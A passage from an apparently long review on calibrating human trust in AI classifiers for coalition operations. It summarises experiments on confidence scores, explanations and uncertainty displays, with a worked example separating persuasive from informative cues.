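This reply has limited force, because Shen doesn't expect users to do all the testing themselves. He wants developers to prepare certificates and present them in plain language, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury. By extension, a coalition partner could test its classifier before sharing it and include the results. But those tests would use old data. Shen warns that good results at one hospital don't show that a model will work at another, and admits that black-box testing can take enormous effort. Without data from the new setting,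 people must infer the model's behaviour from the evidence they have, and he recommends telling them about its uncertainty and about tests for unfamiliar data.

A certificate for the whole classifier also doesn't show the analyst which of today's outputs is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tests one way to make such evidence more specific. The study used an AI that predicted with 80% accuracy whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The researchers trained a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) to find where the AI erred, and used the tree to tell participants how often the AI was right about similar people. Among 272 participants, both this figure and the AI's ordinary confidence score helped people see when to trust a prediction, and the figure appeared slightly more useful than the score. But the researchers had well over 100,000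 labelled records for training and gave each participant ten practice rounds with feedback, neither of which would be available in a new coalition operation.

Shen also grants that interpretability can expose failures with little or no new data, which suits the coalition well. His example is a network that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon in the picture, so anyone can predict that it will fail when there is no spoon. Input C is the same kind of case, with camouflage in place of the spoon. Shen thinks such evidence is good for lowering trust but poor for establishing it, since a model that seems to reason correctly may still perform badly. Like Rudin, he adds that an explanation may itself be wrong, and he cites findings that people can trust a transparent model too much.

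### Where the views part

Tomsett and colleagues, Miller and Shen all want calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, and all see some use for uncertainty estimates. They differ on whether people pay attention to the cues an AI system gives them. In their *Patterns* article, Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge automation bias, but their approach relies on an analyst who reads the explanation and thinks about it. Miller doubts that most people do this, and Shen suspects that many users wouldn't understand an interpretable model.

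Tomsett and colleagues, Shen, and Miller also differ on whether explanations add anything once the user has an uncertainty estimate. Tomsett and colleagues think explanations catch errors such as C that the estimate may miss. Shen accepts explanations as warnings but prefers test results, and Miller thinks that attaching an explanation to a recommendation can make matters worse. Settling this would require an experiment comparing people who receive only the uncertainty estimate with people who also receive an explanation.

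The views also differ on how quickly people can calibrate their trust. Tomsett and colleagues believe that the right information can replace long experience with a system. In Shen's account, somebody must still test the system, even if it isn't the analyst, and Miller's method is for people who have time to consider more than one answer.

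## What experiments show about explanations, uncertainty and reliance

An experiment can settle these disagreements only if it separates better calibration from a mere rise in trust. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the user decides 60 + 5 = 65 cases correctly. The designers then try two cues, one persuasive and one informative:

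| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Persuasive cue | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative cue | 72 | 6 | 86 |

Without a cue, the user accepts 75% of the AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong. The persuasive cue raises this to 90% for both right and wrong answers. The user's accuracy improves, but the user would do better by accepting every answer, which gives 80% accuracy. Only the informative cue helps the user tell right answers from wrong ones. With it, the user accepts 90% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones, and is more accurate than the AI.

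Many early experiments on explanations could not distinguish the two, because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Gagan Bansal, who led the Marvin study, later reviewed eight such experiments with Wu and other colleagues in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They reported that in all eight, the AI would have done better alone. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% unaided and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

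### Confidence scores on their own

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used a task in which people and the AI were closer in ability. They gave 72 online workers eight facts about each of 40 people in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000. For each case, the workers gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, stated as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

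Workers who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those without the score switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The score had this effect even on workers who had to decide whether to delegate a case before seeing the AI's answer. Workers who saw the score relied on the AI more when it was more confident, as calibration requires, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the workers did worse even on the cases where the AI was least confident.

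The score helped so little because, in a yes-or-no task, an answer with an accurate score of 60% is doubtful but still more likely to be right than the opposite answer. Overriding it makes sense only for someone who has information the AI lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI for half the workers, but this made little difference. An analyst who knows how the enemy paints its vehicles might have a bigger advantage.

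People may also misjudge an accurate score. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 online workers forecasts of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 acted as loan officers and saw predictions of repayment. Some saw a neural network's raw probabilities, while others saw probabilities corrected to match how often the event happened. The correction changed neither the workers' stated trust nor how closely their decisions followed the predictions.

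The researchers then made a further adjustment based on prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people perceive probabilities. According to the theory, a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used, 90% feels like about 79%, and 5% feels like about 11%, so the display should show roughly 90% to convey a 79% chance. Decisions in both tasks followed the predictions more closely with the adjusted probabilities than with the accurate ones. But Nizri and colleagues measured agreement with the predictions, not whether the decisions were better. The adjusted figures would also mislead an analyst who passed them on to other software or to a colleague.

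### Explanations added to confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on nine more workers, who saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's answer. These workers did not rely on the AI more when it was more confident. But nine people are too few to rule out a useful effect, and nobody in the study saw an explanation and a confidence score together.

Bansal and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions. Some workers had no help, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted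 passages in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

On the beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or law school questions either. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasive cue does. On the book reviews, it improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot.

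Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design, which added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Workers then agreed less often with answers the AI was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The added argument gave them a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

These results count against the idea that an explanation generally improves on a confidence score. They are less informative about Tomsett and colleagues' Input D, the vehicle with new camouflage, because the reviews came from the same collections as the AI's training data and an ordinary confidence score does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

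Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, looked for benefits other than accuracy. They asked 112 online workers, divided into four groups, to judge whether people earned more than $100,000. One group saw only the AI's answer, and another also saw its confidence. A third group saw both and was told how often each type of answer was correct (91% of the time for "less than $100,000" and 59% for "more"). The fourth group saw all this and charts of which facts mattered in the case at hand and in general. The AI was right in 75% of cases. Every group that saw its confidence did better than that, but adding the accuracy rates and charts did not improve accuracy further.

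Explanations did improve the workers' mental model of how the AI reached its answers. In a test at the end, 64% of those who had seen explanations could name the fact that mattered most to the AI in a given case, and nobody in the other groups could. They were also better at predicting the AI's answers and at saying what change to a case would reverse them. But they were no better at judging whether an answer was wrong, so the test didn't show that they knew the AI's error boundary any better, though it had only two questions on this. When worker and AI were both confident, accuracy fell slightly in the group with explanations.

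The simple track record seemed to influence people more. When workers were unsure and the AI was confident, those who knew the two percentages switched to "less than $100,000" in 89% of cases and to "more" in 41%. For workers who saw only the confidence score, the figures were 60% and 57% respectively. There were too few such cases for a reliable statistical test, but the pattern fits Max Shen's proposal to give users evidence of a model's past behaviour.

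Users' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. The DAIS alliance itself studied which kinds of explanation users prefer, but people can like an explanation because it makes a wrong answer convincing. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 70% of workers found the AI useful when it came with adaptive explanations prepared by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their decisions were no more accurate with the explanations.

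### Explaining the uncertainty itself

A system could explain why it is unsure instead of explaining its answer, as Kaplan and colleagues had wanted in 2018. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. The method reconstructs each input from the features the classifier extracted, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of uncertainty. It then weights the error in each part of the input by how much that part mattered to the prediction.

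In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.92, of which 0.48 came from the entry recording him as a smoker. An oncologist commented that doctors must know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. Users can use this kind of explanation to decide what to find out next.

The user study had only five participants, all medical experts. Each looked at nine images of blood cells with the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six predictions were wrong, and three of those had low uncertainty. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After seeing the explanation of the uncertainty, they tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts became more confident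 in one of these predictions because the explanation matched their own doubts.

Wang and colleagues studied only five experts, so one trusting expert could account for half of the 12 errors. Without a control group, the study also can't show whether the experts would have agreed more or less often without the scores. For half of the wrong predictions, the uncertainty score was low, which gave the experts a reason to agree. The study does show that an uncertainty score doesn't reliably stop experts from accepting a wrong answer. It remains unclear whether explaining the score leads to better decisions, because the experts reported only changes in their confidence.

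### Uncertainty in a language model's answers

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing this uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older, small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw shading on doubtful words. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

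Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the model was right and from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the shading acted much like the persuasive cue. The diagram did not change agreement, but it led people to check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%.

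The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between them. The fall in checking still matters because, if people use the display instead of checking, their decisions depend heavily on the quality of the estimates. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident.

### Soldiers and a drone that states its certainty

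Few experiments on these questions involve soldiers. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. Participants watched videos of two searches of abandoned buildings, filmed in virtual reality from the searcher's point of view. A small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. In one building its reports included a certainty figure, such as 70%, and in the other they did not. On the second floor of each building the drone missed a danger, either a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode.

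Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale before the mistake, after it, and after the next piece of advice. On average, civilians gave the drone 3.62 when it stated its certainty and 3.36 when it did not. The military averages were 3.54 and 3.35. Both differences were statistically significant. Among civilians, trust also fell less after the mistake if the drone had stated its certainty. This effect was not significant in the military group. However, Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so these results do not establish that soldiers and civilians differ.

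This experiment measured participants' self-reported trust, not its calibration. Participants watched the search but had no chance to accept the drone's good advice or reject its bad advice. Stating a certainty of 70% may have prepared them for a mistake, which would make a smaller loss of trust reasonable. It may equally have made the drone sound more competent than it was. Three pieces of advice per building are too few to show whether the drone's percentages were accurate.

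The experiment also illustrates why the listener matters in Lasswell's model of communication. Half the participants heard the drone explain its mistake and apologize. This helped restore civilians' trust but had no significant effect on the military group. Some soldiers later said that colleagues would admit they were wrong but would not usually say "I am sorry".

### How quickly people adjust

Tomsett and colleagues' central claim is about how quickly people calibrate their trust, and most of these experiments were not designed to test that. Before the main task, Zhang and colleagues gave their workers 20 practice cases with the correct answers, and Papantonis and Belle gave theirs 12. Bansal and colleagues told workers the correct answer after each review. An analyst using an unfamiliar classifier would not have this help.

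Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory address the coalition problem in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper with no new experiments. They conclude from earlier studies that trust can lag well behind changes in a system's reliability. People react more strongly to failures than to successes, and they adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience with a steady system. Adjusting less makes sense while reliability stays constant, but it is harmful when the data drift.

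This inertia strengthens the case for giving people a new cue with every output, but it is also a reason to doubt that they will respond to the cue quickly enough. Marusich and colleagues note that most studies used systems whose reliability stayed constant. They cite recent evidence that alerting people when they seem to trust a system too much or too little can reduce the lag.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to those a new user faces. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a map of the pixels that mattered, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data. The reliability score is much closer to epistemic uncertainty than an ordinary confidence score is. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its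 accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with the AI's actual performance on the cases each person had seen.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence against rapid calibration, because participants did not learn the correct diagnoses and the researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. All participants also saw the same three cues, so the study can't show whether calibration would have been worse without them.

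Ventura and colleagues varied how they introduced the AI to people. They told one group that blurring or rotating an image slightly could change the AI's prediction. This warning affected how people rated individual cases, though not consistently. The cases people saw accounted for much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. People's ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Asking people how much they trust an AI may therefore reveal little beyond how accurate they think it is. A test of rapid calibration would need to record which of the AI's answers people accept, starting with the first case.
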